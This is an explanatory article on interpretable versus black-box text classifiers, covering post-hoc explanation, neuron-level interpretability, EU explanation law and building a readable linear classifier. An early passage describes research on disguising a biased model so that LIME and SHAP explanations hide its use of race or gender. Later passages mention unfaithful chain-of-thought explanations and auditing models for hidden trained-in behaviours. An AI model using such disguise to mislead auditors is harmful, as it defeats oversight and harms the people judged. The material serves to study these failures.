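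Slack and colleagues' disguised model had three parts. A detector, built from 100 decision trees, classified each record as real or altered. Real records went to a biased classifier, and altered records went to one that relied on a harmless decoy feature. The biased classifier used race alone for 6,172 defendants in the COMPAS data and for 1,994 US communities with crime statistics, and gender alone for 1,000 German loan applicants. The researchers set aside a tenth of each data set for testing.

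The disguise worked almost completely against LIME. For one defendant, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the decoy received a coefficient of magnitude 0.42. The decoy ranked first for every test record in the COMPAS and communities data and for 91% of the loan applicants. The disguise was less effective against SHAP. It removed race or gender from the top rank for 84% of the COMPAS records, 100% of the communities and 85% of the loan applicants. When the innocuous classifier used two decoys, the success rate fell to 67% for COMPAS and 71% for the communities.

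The model built to fool SHAP also reproduced less of the discrimination it was meant to hide. It matched the biased classifier's decisions on 91% of the COMPAS records, 80% of the loan applicants and only 75% of the communities, whereas the model that fooled LIME matched them on every test record.

All three data sets are tables, and Slack and colleagues didn't test the attack on text. It would probably work there too, because deleting random words leaves fragments such as "acting but the slow" that a detector could easily recognise. Researchers are still working on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

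The attack requires a dishonest developer, but misleading explanations can arise without one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, which didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons, found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to track human emotions. The paper collects similar cases from AI. Feature attribution (the family that includes LIME, SHAP and saliency) and several methods that examine a network's internals can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters.

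A faithful explanation of a random network should look like nonsense, because the network has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. Few LIME users now do anything like this. Barbiero and colleagues measured a weak link between an LLM's answers and its chains of thought, which is another reason to ask for such tests before accepting an explanation that merely reads well.

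### Rudin's argument and two replies

Rudin writes that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong." If an explanation matched everything the black box computes, it would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation must therefore differ from the black box somewhere, and its users usually don't know where. A surrogate model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, which in Rudin's view is enough to undermine trust in both.

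Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, concede that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, call a simple model its own best explanation. Both groups accept much of the criticism of post-hoc explanation, but they disagree with Rudin about whether an incomplete explanation is worth having.

Rudin's argument rules out complete explanations, but not partial ones that are exactly true. "Any text that contains 'not' gets a 0" is true of the small black box, but it couldn't replace the whole model. LIME and SHAP don't produce statements like this. Anchors, a later method by the inventors of LIME, comes closer by searching for conditions under which the prediction rarely changes, although it also tests them on altered inputs.

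Another of Rudin's points, that a surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs while using different features, is harder to answer. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS may depend on those two and never use race directly. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions". That term fairly describes ProPublica's model, which would still have been worth publishing as a summary because a pattern in the scores can harm people whichever variables produce it.

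One reply to Rudin is that partial explanations help developers find mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of which were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. Training without many of the misleading words lowered accuracy on the newsgroup posts to 88.6% but raised it on the web pages to 69.0%.

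Ribeiro and colleagues also recruited people with no machine-learning expertise through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The recruits looked at LIME explanations of the worse classifier and marked words it shouldn't use. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total, removed about 200 words and made the classifier work much better on the web pages.

In a separate experiment, 27 graduate students judged a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten trusted it before seeing the explanations and three afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The researchers had deliberately built in one conspicuous flaw and had no comparison group that answered twice without explanations, so the size of the effect may be different in real projects.

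LIME and SHAP are useful for finding faults in a model but provide poor evidence that it has none. Rudin objects that a developer with an explanation has two models to troubleshoot. This is a real drawback, but debugging can tolerate a fairly unreliable explanation because the developer can check each suspicion. If LIME highlights "Posting", for example, the developer can delete the word from a few hundred posts and count how many labels change. An auditor certifying a model has nothing further to check when an explanation doesn't mention race, and the experiments by Slack and colleagues show that this omission proves little about whether the model uses race.

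The other reply is that some black boxes have no readable substitute. Rudin had not encountered a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, though Leonelli's point about LLMs suggests that some now exist. Even so, Leonelli rejects post-hoc explanation. Someone who challenges a LIME explanation of a refused benefit is challenging an approximation built by a different system, so a successful challenge doesn't show that the decision was wrong. An organisation with no substitute may have to accept weak explanations, but that doesn't make them more faithful.

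### Reading the network's internals

Mechanistic interpretability also begins after training, but its researchers study the network's own parts instead of fitting a surrogate to its outputs. To test whether a component has a certain function, a researcher can switch that component off and see whether the output changes as expected.

The obvious components to study are neurons, the individual units in a network's layers. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons were unsuitable because many of them respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to represent the neurons' activity as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. Rudin's complaint about second models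 applies here too, because a sparse autoencoder only approximates the original network.

Several groups returned to neurons in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a language model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. They also used neurons to trace the chains of components behind particular outputs.

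In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. A well-known neuron in an early image network responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

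Cammarata looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations, which the essay calls poles. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight LLM, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. On this account, many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one of them and added the others step by step. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

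Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because it rarely includes closely related topics, such as Utah for a neuron that responds to Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

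In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on text about password cracking and on text about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist, which explains a mixture that looks arbitrary from the inputs alone. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were spread over many neurons, so making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

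*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and the essay's could both be roughly right, since researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still know very little about how they produce an answer together.

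The best evidence on that gap comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group that posts as inneratom-ai. The group counted how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token to keep prediction error from rising more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The group hasn't yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

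If these findings hold, an LLM would still be a black box, but mainly because of its scale. A network in which most neurons have a meaning that a person can name is much closer to being decomposable in Lipton's sense, but a person still couldn't follow its calculation. At 286,000 neurons per token, a 200-token review involves about 57 million neuron activations, compared with a few hundred weights in a linear classifier. The neurons also feed into one another from layer to layer, and attention carries information between words, so nobody could add up the contributions as one can with word weights.

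Software can search through far more neurons than a person could read. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model through further training. As with LIME, this is debugging, but the auditor can test a suspicion on the network itself by switching a neuron off.

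## Deciding whether a task needs a glass box

Before choosing between a glass box and a black box, a developer needs to know how serious an error would be, who must be able to contest a result, how much accuracy a readable model would lose, and how much work that model would take to maintain. People also need different kinds of explanation. A researcher with full access to an LLM can switch off a neuron and see what changes, but someone whose benefit application the LLM has rejected cannot, and probably wants a different kind of answer.

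### What an error costs and who contests it

According to Rudin, the two main reasons to want a model that people can understand are high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. Plenty of language software involves neither, or gives its users an easier way to find mistakes. Someone who dictates "meet at nine" and sees "meet at wine" knows immediately that the speech recognition went wrong. Anyone can likewise check a character-recognition program's output against the scanned page. Developers have studied both problems for decades and can measure the error rates precisely. The inputs are sound waves and pixels, which nobody could interpret one at a time, so a readable version of either program would be hard to build and of little use.

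Transparency matters less when people can check a system's output directly, even if a mistake would be dangerous. If a transcript has "fifty milligrams" where the doctor said "fifteen", the remedy is to keep the recording and check every dose against it. Some outputs can't be checked this way. On the day of a bail hearing, no one can know whether the defendant will be arrested again, and whether an applicant deserves a benefit is partly a matter of judgement, so people can only examine how the system reached its answer.

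US courts use COMPAS, a program whose workings are secret, to predict re-arrest. According to Rudin, it ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to account for this themselves, but many may not know that. With a readable model, they could see that the charge was missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistyped 1% of them at random, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. A defendant who can't see how the entries affect the score is unlikely to know which ones to dispute.

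How much of a model has to be readable depends on who is reading it. Calderon and Reichart (2024) point out in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* that a doctor wants an explanation of the prediction for one patient, while a scientist wants to learn about general patterns. A linear classifier with a million n-grams could serve the doctor, but the scientist would need a much smaller model. Some regulators may not need a readable model at all. If they are worried that a system works less well for one group than another, comparing its error rates for the two groups may be enough.

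### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages and past convictions. Many researchers believe there is a trade-off between readability and accuracy, and a well-known chart of it comes from an announcement by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Rudin notes that the chart's axes have no units and that it was not generated from data.

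Rudin's evidence includes a three-rule model, found by the CORELS algorithm, that uses only age and the number of past crimes. It predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses 130 factors. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included engineers' free-text notes and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and processing it again. Their most accurate models had few features, all of them meaningful.

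Rudin makes a more general argument that a data set usually allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple. This is much more plausible for some data than for others. It is plausible for predicting whether a person will be arrested again, because that depends on many things that no form records. This limits every model to roughly the same accuracy, which a simple model can also reach. People have also already picked out much of the useful information by choosing to record age and past convictions.

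Neither point applies well to raw text. A film review usually contains everything a reader needs to tell whether the reviewer liked the film, so high accuracy is possible, and a model gains accuracy by handling sentences such as "I expected to hate this". The text doesn't come in meaningful columns, and creating them is most of the task. Thousands of models may still have nearly equal accuracy, but they could all be complicated. If a developer trains the same neural network a thousand times from different random starting values, the resulting models will have similar scores, but none will be readable.

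Readable classifiers such as Suvanto's are still well suited to film reviews, presumably because most reviewers reveal their verdict in single words and short phrases. For open-ended conversation or summarising a long contract, no readable model performs nearly as well as current LLMs. A developer who wants transparency in these tasks has to separate the decision from the language processing, as in Leonelli's proposed design.

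The only way to settle the question for a particular task is to build a good readable model and test it. Rudin complains that many researchers never try, because they assume it will fail and were trained in deep learning but not in interpretable models. Companies have another reason not to try, because it is hard to charge per prediction for a three-rule model that anyone can copy.

### A test on medical devices

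Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, compared readable and opaque models on a task where errors matter. China's medical regulator puts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II or Class III (high risk), and a higher class means stricter checks. The researchers trained models to predict a device's class from its description, using 42,000 Chinese descriptions from the official register. They also tested two LLMs, with no training for the task, on 1,000 of the descriptions.

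| Model | Accuracy | F1 score on Class I | Interpretability rating (out of 5) | Reported running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82% | 0.20 | 3 | 0.02 |
| Random forest | 84% | 0.32 | 1 | 0.23 |
| XGBoost | 86% | 0.34 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Convolutional network | 88% | 0.50 | 3 | 0.003 |
| Recurrent network | 74% | 0.14 | 3 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B (LLM) | 46% | 0.15 | 5 | 4.0 |

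XGBoost adds up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A convolutional network detects patterns in short stretches of its input, and a recurrent network processes its input in order. At first sight, logistic regression is six percentage points less accurate than the best model. However, the recurrent network did worse than logistic regression despite being more complex.

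The convolutional network's 88% is doubtful, however. Han and colleagues also report recall, the share of devices in each class that a model labels correctly. For this network it was 39% in Class I, 75% in Class II and 83% in Class III. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of these three, so on the same test set it can't be higher than 83%. XGBoost's figures are consistent, so its four-point lead over logistic regression is the safer estimate.

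Even the four-point difference doesn't measure the accuracy lost by using a glass box, because the logistic regression wasn't a glass box. Its inputs were 768 embedding values from BERT, a pretrained language model, rather than words. The researchers inspected word probabilities in a naive Bayes model, a simple classifier that treats each word as independent evidence, but the naive Bayes model in their accuracy table, which scored only 52%, also used embeddings. Hand-written rules received five stars for accuracy, although the results tables don't include a test of them. The study therefore has no accuracy figure for any model whose inputs and steps are both readable.

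The interpretability ratings are weaker still. DeepSeek received full marks because it can write reasons for its answers, but in one of the paper's examples, an LLM put a Class III device in Class II and gave an explanation that was plausible but not faithful, or even correct. The "experts" who discussed the results were copies of GPT-4 that the researchers had told to play roles such as compliance officer and start-up CEO. Both LLMs tested were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the 46% accuracy doesn't show what current LLMs could do.

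The figures for separate classes are more useful. Of every 1,000 Class III devices, logistic regression correctly identified 830 and XGBoost 870, so logistic regression would have put 40 more devices at risk of missing checks that protect patients. Logistic regression was better at recognising Class I devices, finding 37% of them against XGBoost's 26%. Putting a low-risk device in too high a class mainly wastes the manufacturer's and the regulator's time. A regulator who cares most about patient safety would weigh these errors very differently from a manufacturer.

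A readable classifier that also reached 82% on this task would make 180 errors in every 1,000 devices, against 140 for XGBoost. If all errors were equally harmful, the readable model would be better only if its reviewers caught at least 40 more errors than reviewers using XGBoost. They would have to catch 22% of its errors if the XGBoost reviewers caught none, and 30% if the XGBoost reviewers caught a tenth. A developer can run a trial to measure how many errors reviewers catch with each model before choosing one.

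A regulator can use different models for different tasks. Han and colleagues suggest fast models for screening large batches, readable models for ambiguous cases and legal audits, and human experts for high-risk devices.

### The cost of upkeep

Han and colleagues object to hand-written rules mainly because someone has to revise them whenever the regulations change, which is impractical on a large scale. This objection is fair when there are thousands of interacting rules, but less persuasive when the change is itself a clear rule. For example, if a regulator moves all diagnostic software from Class II to Class III, an editor can update the corresponding rule the same day. A trained model has learned from decisions under the old regulation, and there are not yet any decisions under the new one to retrain it on.

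Rules can become outdated when the language changes, even if the regulation doesn't. Manufacturers invent new names for similar products, and each name may need another rule. A trained model may recognise the resemblance or can learn it from recent examples, but someone who knows the regulations has to label those examples.

Hardware also affects the choice. An agency can run logistic regression on its own ordinary computers, but a large LLM may need rented machines, and sending confidential applications to them raises privacy problems.

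### What European law requires

Two European Union laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, give people rights to information about automated decisions. Both laws require explanations but not a glass box, and a developer who can't explain a black box well enough may have to replace it.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain personal data, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

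The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company can't avoid this duty by arguing that its system is too complicated. It also can't fulfill the duty by just handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

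A glass box is neither necessary nor sufficient for complying with the GDPR. A company could publish all 10,000 weights of a linear classifier and still break the law, because an ordinary applicant couldn't make sense of them. A company with a black box could explain a rejection by running the applicant's data again with a higher income and truthfully reporting that the answer changed from no to yes. This works well for a form with an income field but less well for a letter, because there are endless ways to reword a letter and most give the writer nothing useful to contest.

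The words "actually applied" also come close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful, which post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP often fail to meet. The Court didn't discuss these methods, so it is uncertain whether a company could rely on them.

Companies can't easily avoid the GDPR by having another firm make the final decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier CJEU ruling (2023) on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

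The AI Act has separate duties that begin at different times. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several of them. As of December 2026, the position is as follows:

| Article | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and label synthetic content and deepfakes | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking the output of generators already on the market by August |
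| 13 | Make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 86 | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026, but probably with little effect before 2 December 2027 |

Article 50, the part most relevant to chatbots, requires a company to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but not to explain how the machine works.

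Article 86 is closer to the GDPR right. The version reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that rely on the output of a high-risk system, so it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, so it has applied since August. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the amended text doesn't explain how anyone could use the right before then.

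The high-risk rules cover a system already in use on their start date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office could therefore run an old system for several more years before the high-risk requirements apply to it, although the GDPR already applies.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, Europe's main federation of consumer groups, calls for explanations under Article 86 that let people challenge a decision effectively. To apply that standard, a court would have to ask whether the applicant learned something worth contesting, which it could not determine from the type of model alone.

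### Whether people can use transparency

People who argue for readable models often assume that users who can see how a model works will notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. They all used the same model, so any difference came from what they could see.

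Participants who saw the weights of a model with only two features were better at predicting its output, as Lipton's idea of simulatability would suggest. But they didn't follow the model's advice more closely. Participants who could see the weights were also worse at spotting and correcting a model's large mistakes. The researchers suspect the extra numbers overloaded them.

The participants were members of the public estimating apartment prices, and an experienced reviewer of medical devices might do better. Still, a text classifier usually has far more weights to display than an apartment price model. A developer who expects transparency to help reviewers catch an extra 40 errors in every 1,000 devices should test whether it does, because it could lower the number they catch.

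People may also misunderstand a weight that is correct. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained logistic regression classifiers on single words from Amazon reviews. The classifiers were accurate, with F1 scores of at least 0.90, but some of their weights looked wrong. "Problems" counted as evidence for a positive review, because customers often write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" counted as evidence for a negative one, because customers usually mention the fit of a car part only when it doesn't fit.

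Qu and colleagues showed 300 people words of this kind and asked whether each one pointed to a positive or a negative review. Those who relied on intuition alone were right half the time, no better than guessing. In only a quarter of their answers, they both chose the right direction and accepted that the classifier should use the word. Other participants had help, such as a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, a set of example reviews, or a list of common phrases.

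The pie chart alone led to more correct answers, but participants didn't find it significantly more understandable or trustworthy than having no help. A pie chart combined with examples or phrases improved both their answers and their opinion of the system. None of the tools made them more confident.

The researchers chose these words because they were puzzling, so the results don't mean that people misread half the weights in a classifier. Words like "great" and "terrible" don't confuse people. But reviewers are most likely to want to "correct" the puzzling weights, and removing any one of the words in the main test made a classifier significantly worse. A team that invites people to edit a glass box should show them the training examples behind each weight. It could also find the confusing words automatically, because a language model's predictions of which sentiment a word suggests closely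 matched people's guesses (a correlation of 0.91).

Specialists also have trouble with explanations, though mostly with post-hoc ones. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people from companies and universities who work on explaining language models. Eight used SHAP-based methods and seven used LIME. Eleven of the 15 found their methods insufficient for their purposes. Only one, in financial services, mentioned using a readable model, a decision tree for classifying text.

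The interviewees commonly reported that models designed to be explainable perform worse. Their experience deserves some weight, but the study didn't measure the drop in performance, and people who rarely build readable models may not be the best judges of how well such models can perform. Industry interviewees also struggled to work out what regulations such as the AI Act require of them. The interviews ended in September 2024, before the CJEU's ruling on credit scores and the new dates for the AI Act.

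Calderon and Reichart used an LLM to sort about 2,000 papers on interpretability by method and field. After LLMs spread, nearly half of the papers from fields outside language research used natural-language explanations, and very few examined a model's internal components. Such explanations are easy to read, which is probably why they are popular despite doubts about their faithfulness.

People using a readable model still need to know the subject. Dhaini and colleagues describe an engineer who couldn't make sense of the explanations for a model's decisions about medical texts because the engineer lacked the medical knowledge to tell whether the highlighted terms were good reasons. A linear classifier would have listed its terms faithfully, but the engineer would still have needed a doctor to judge them.

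## Building a transparent text classifier

A group at Chalmers University of Technology has measured how accurate a readable text classifier can be on two tasks. The classifier is linear and uses words and short phrases as its features. In *An interpretable method for automated classification of spoken transcripts and written text*, Wahde, Della Vedova and colleagues (2023) trained it to tell spoken sentences from written ones. Suvanto, also in the group, then adapted it to film reviews.

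### The procedure

1. Clean the text. The Chalmers researchers remove markup, convert everything to lowercase and collapse repeated spaces, so that "GREAT" and "great" count as the same word. Many developers also delete very common words such as "is" and "the", but Suvanto kept them and let training adjust their weights.
2. Split it into tokens. Each word and each punctuation mark becomes one token. Neural networks usually work with pieces of words, which keeps the vocabulary small, but a weight attached to a fragment would be harder to read.
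3. Extract n-grams. With single words alone, the spoken/written classifier reached an accuracy of 0.943, and adding two-word phrases raised this to 0.953. Three-word phrases made it slightly worse. *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* similarly reports that the accuracy of plain n-gram models levels off or falls as n grows.
4. Drop the rare ones. A phrase that occurs once or twice in training says little about new texts. Wahde and colleagues required three occurrences, which left 4.47 million features. Requiring 100 left only 219,000 and lowered the F1 score from 0.956 to 0.953, so a developer can make this model 20 times smaller at almost no cost.
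5. Choose starting weights between −1 and 1. In the spoken/written classifier, a feature that occurs c₁ times in written sentences and c₀ times in spoken ones starts at (c₁ − c₀)/(c₁ + c₀).
6. Classify every training text with the current weights.
7. Update all the weights once, using the errors from the whole pass, and repeat from step 6.
8. Keep the version that does best on the validation texts, which play no part in the updates. For spoken and written sentences, this was the version from the tenth pass.

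The classifier in step 6 computes a score for each text:

s = α + Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here α is the bias, wᵢ is the weight of feature i, and fᵢ is the number of times it occurs in the text. If s is at least 0, the text belongs to Class 1 (a positive review, or a written sentence). Otherwise it belongs to Class 0. Wahde and colleagues also divide the score by the number of features in the sentence plus one, and add a small correction for sentence length.

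Step 7 uses two formulas:

eᵢ = (1/γᵢ) Σⱼ vᵢⱼ(Ĉⱼ − Cⱼ)

wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηeᵢ

The sum runs over all training texts. Cⱼ is the correct class of text j, Ĉⱼ is the predicted class, vᵢⱼ is the number of times feature i occurs in that text, and γᵢ is the number of times it occurs in the whole training set. A correctly classified text adds nothing to the error, because Ĉⱼ − Cⱼ is zero. The learning rate η controls the size of each correction. The bias changes in the same way, using the average of Ĉⱼ − Cⱼ over all texts.

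The perceptron, an older method for training linear classifiers, corrects the weights after every text, so the order of the texts affects the result and developers have to shuffle them. The order makes no difference when the weights are updated only once per pass through all the texts.

### A worked example

In Suvanto's final film-review classifier, "great" has a weight of about 1.06 and "terrible" about −1.56. If the bias and all the other weights were zero, a review containing each word once would score 1.06 − 1.56 = −0.50, so the classifier would label it negative.

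Suppose this review is a training example and its correct label is positive. The classifier predicted class 0, but the correct class is 1, a difference of −1. If "terrible" occurs four times in the training set and the classifier makes no other mistakes, the error for "terrible" is −1/4 = −0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, its new weight is −1.56 − 0.1 × (−0.25) = −1.535.

The weight of "great" also changes. If "great" also occurs four times, its weight rises to 1.085 and the review's score is −0.45 on the next pass. Ignoring the bias, ten such passes would bring the score to 0 and put the review in the positive class.

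Dividing by γᵢ makes one mistake change a rare word's weight much more than a common word's. If "terrible" occurred 4,000 times, the same mistake would move its weight by only 0.000025. A single odd review can therefore greatly change the weight of a rare word, while the weights of common words depend on many reviews.

### Spoken or written?

Wahde and colleagues collected 13.6 million sentences. The spoken sentences came from transcripts of National Public Radio programmes and the radio show *This American Life*, and the written ones came from randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. They left out sentences of fewer than five tokens because such short sentences could often belong to either class. They used about five-sevenths of the sentences for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

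| Method | Accuracy, spoken or written | Accuracy, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Classical methods, such as logistic regression | 0.834–0.927 | 0.873–0.912 |
| Chalmers linear classifier | 0.953 | 0.925 |
| Neural networks | 0.931–0.973 | 0.860–0.965 |

DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was the best neural network on the first task. It made about 20 fewer errors per 1,000 sentences than the linear classifier, but took roughly 60 hours to train on a graphics processor. The linear classifier reached its best version in under four minutes on a desktop computer.

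The lead over the classical methods is less impressive than it looks, because those methods had only single words as features and ran largely on standard settings. When Wahde and colleagues gave their own classifier single words from the same standard tokeniser, its F1 score was 0.939, against 0.932 for the best classical method. Their own tokeniser, which keeps more distinct words, raised the score to 0.947, and adding two-word phrases raised it to 0.956. More than two-thirds of the gain came from better features, which logistic regression could also use. The comparison supports a complaint in their paper that researchers put great effort into tuning neural networks and then compare them with untuned classical methods.

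The size of the score also indicates how far to trust a prediction. Wahde and colleagues grouped the validation sentences into narrow bands by how far their scores were from zero, then measured the accuracy in each band. In one band, the classifier was right 98.35% of the time on validation sentences and 98.32% on test sentences. About 55% of the sentences fell in bands with an accuracy of at least 0.99. An organisation could let the classifier handle texts like these and send the uncertain ones to a person.

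The group built an online tool that highlights the words and phrases that pushed a sentence towards each class. It can also show every weight, so a user can repeat the whole calculation.

### Film reviews and borrowed features

The film-review classifier, built from the 20,000 training reviews in the IMDB collection, reached a test accuracy of 0.8948. Suvanto noticed that it did better on reviews in which it recognised more of the words and phrases. A feature that never occurred in training has no weight, so the classifier ignores it, even if a human reader would find it informative.

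Suvanto therefore gathered 25.3 million critic and user reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, removed any that duplicated IMDB reviews, and trained a second set of weights on about 20 million of them. In the final classifier, a feature with a weight in both sets gets the average, and a feature with a weight only in the Rotten Tomatoes set keeps that weight.

Accuracy rose to 0.9247, which meant about 750 fewer errors in the 25,000 test reviews. Nothing else Suvanto tried made much difference, including adding grammatical classes as features, giving less weight to sentences that only describe the plot, and deleting features with weights near zero.

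The extension keeps the model readable, since the result is still one list of weights. But it needed about a thousand times as many labelled reviews as the original training set, and the classical methods in the comparison didn't have this extra data. Film fans rate enormous numbers of films for free, but hospitals and courts, where people most want readable models, have no comparable supply of labelled text. Suvanto's preliminary results suggest that features from one subject area can help in another, which would make the method much more useful in hospitals and courts.

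### How far behind the best models?

The best neural result in Suvanto's comparison, 0.965, leaves newer models very little room for improvement. About 2.9% of the test labels are wrong, so a reader who judged every review correctly would score only about 0.971. The linear classifier is therefore at most about 4.6 percentage points behind perfect reading on this test, or some 1,150 reviews out of 25,000.

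A model that scored well above 0.971 would have to match many of the wrong labels, which it could do if they were in its training data. Suvanto warns of this problem, known as data contamination. LLMs train on enormous amounts of text from the web, and the IMDB reviews have been public since 2011, so a model's training data may include the test reviews. Suvanto could search the Rotten Tomatoes data for copies of IMDB reviews and delete them, but an outsider usually can't do the same with an LLM's training data.

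The gap can be wider on other tasks, particularly for rare classes. In *Natural Language Processing Models for Robust Document Categorization*, Roszczyk, Tecza and colleagues (2026) sorted 11,879 IT support tickets into three types. Naive Bayes reached about 94%, and BERT exceeded 99%. In its best run, naive Bayes found only 55% of the rarest type, requests for changes. However, naive Bayes is about the simplest readable classifier, and the study didn't test a carefully tuned linear one, so a good glass-box model would probably trail BERT by less than five points.

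### Learning rules instead of weights

A linear classifier on single words can require several words to occur together if its threshold is high enough, but it can't always combine several such rules. If it accepts "rash" with "penicillin" and "swelling" with "aspirin", it must also accept at least one of "rash" with "swelling" and "penicillin" with "aspirin". A Tsetlin machine avoids this problem by learning each combination as a separate rule. It is named after M. L. Tsetlin, who devised its basic component in the Soviet Union around 1960. *Using the Tsetlin Machine to Learn Human-Interpretable Rules for High-Accuracy Text Categorization* (Berge, Granmo and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to apply it to text classification, with hospital records as the main example.

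Each rule, called a clause, is a list of words that must be present and words that must be absent. One clause might require "rash", "reaction" and "penicillin". Half the clauses vote for the category when a text meets their conditions, and the other half vote against it. The machine assigns the category if the votes in favour outnumber the votes against.

Training determines which conditions go into each clause. Every possible condition has a counter, which in Berge and colleagues' example runs from 1 to 200. The condition belongs to the clause only if its counter is above 100. Two kinds of feedback change the counters.

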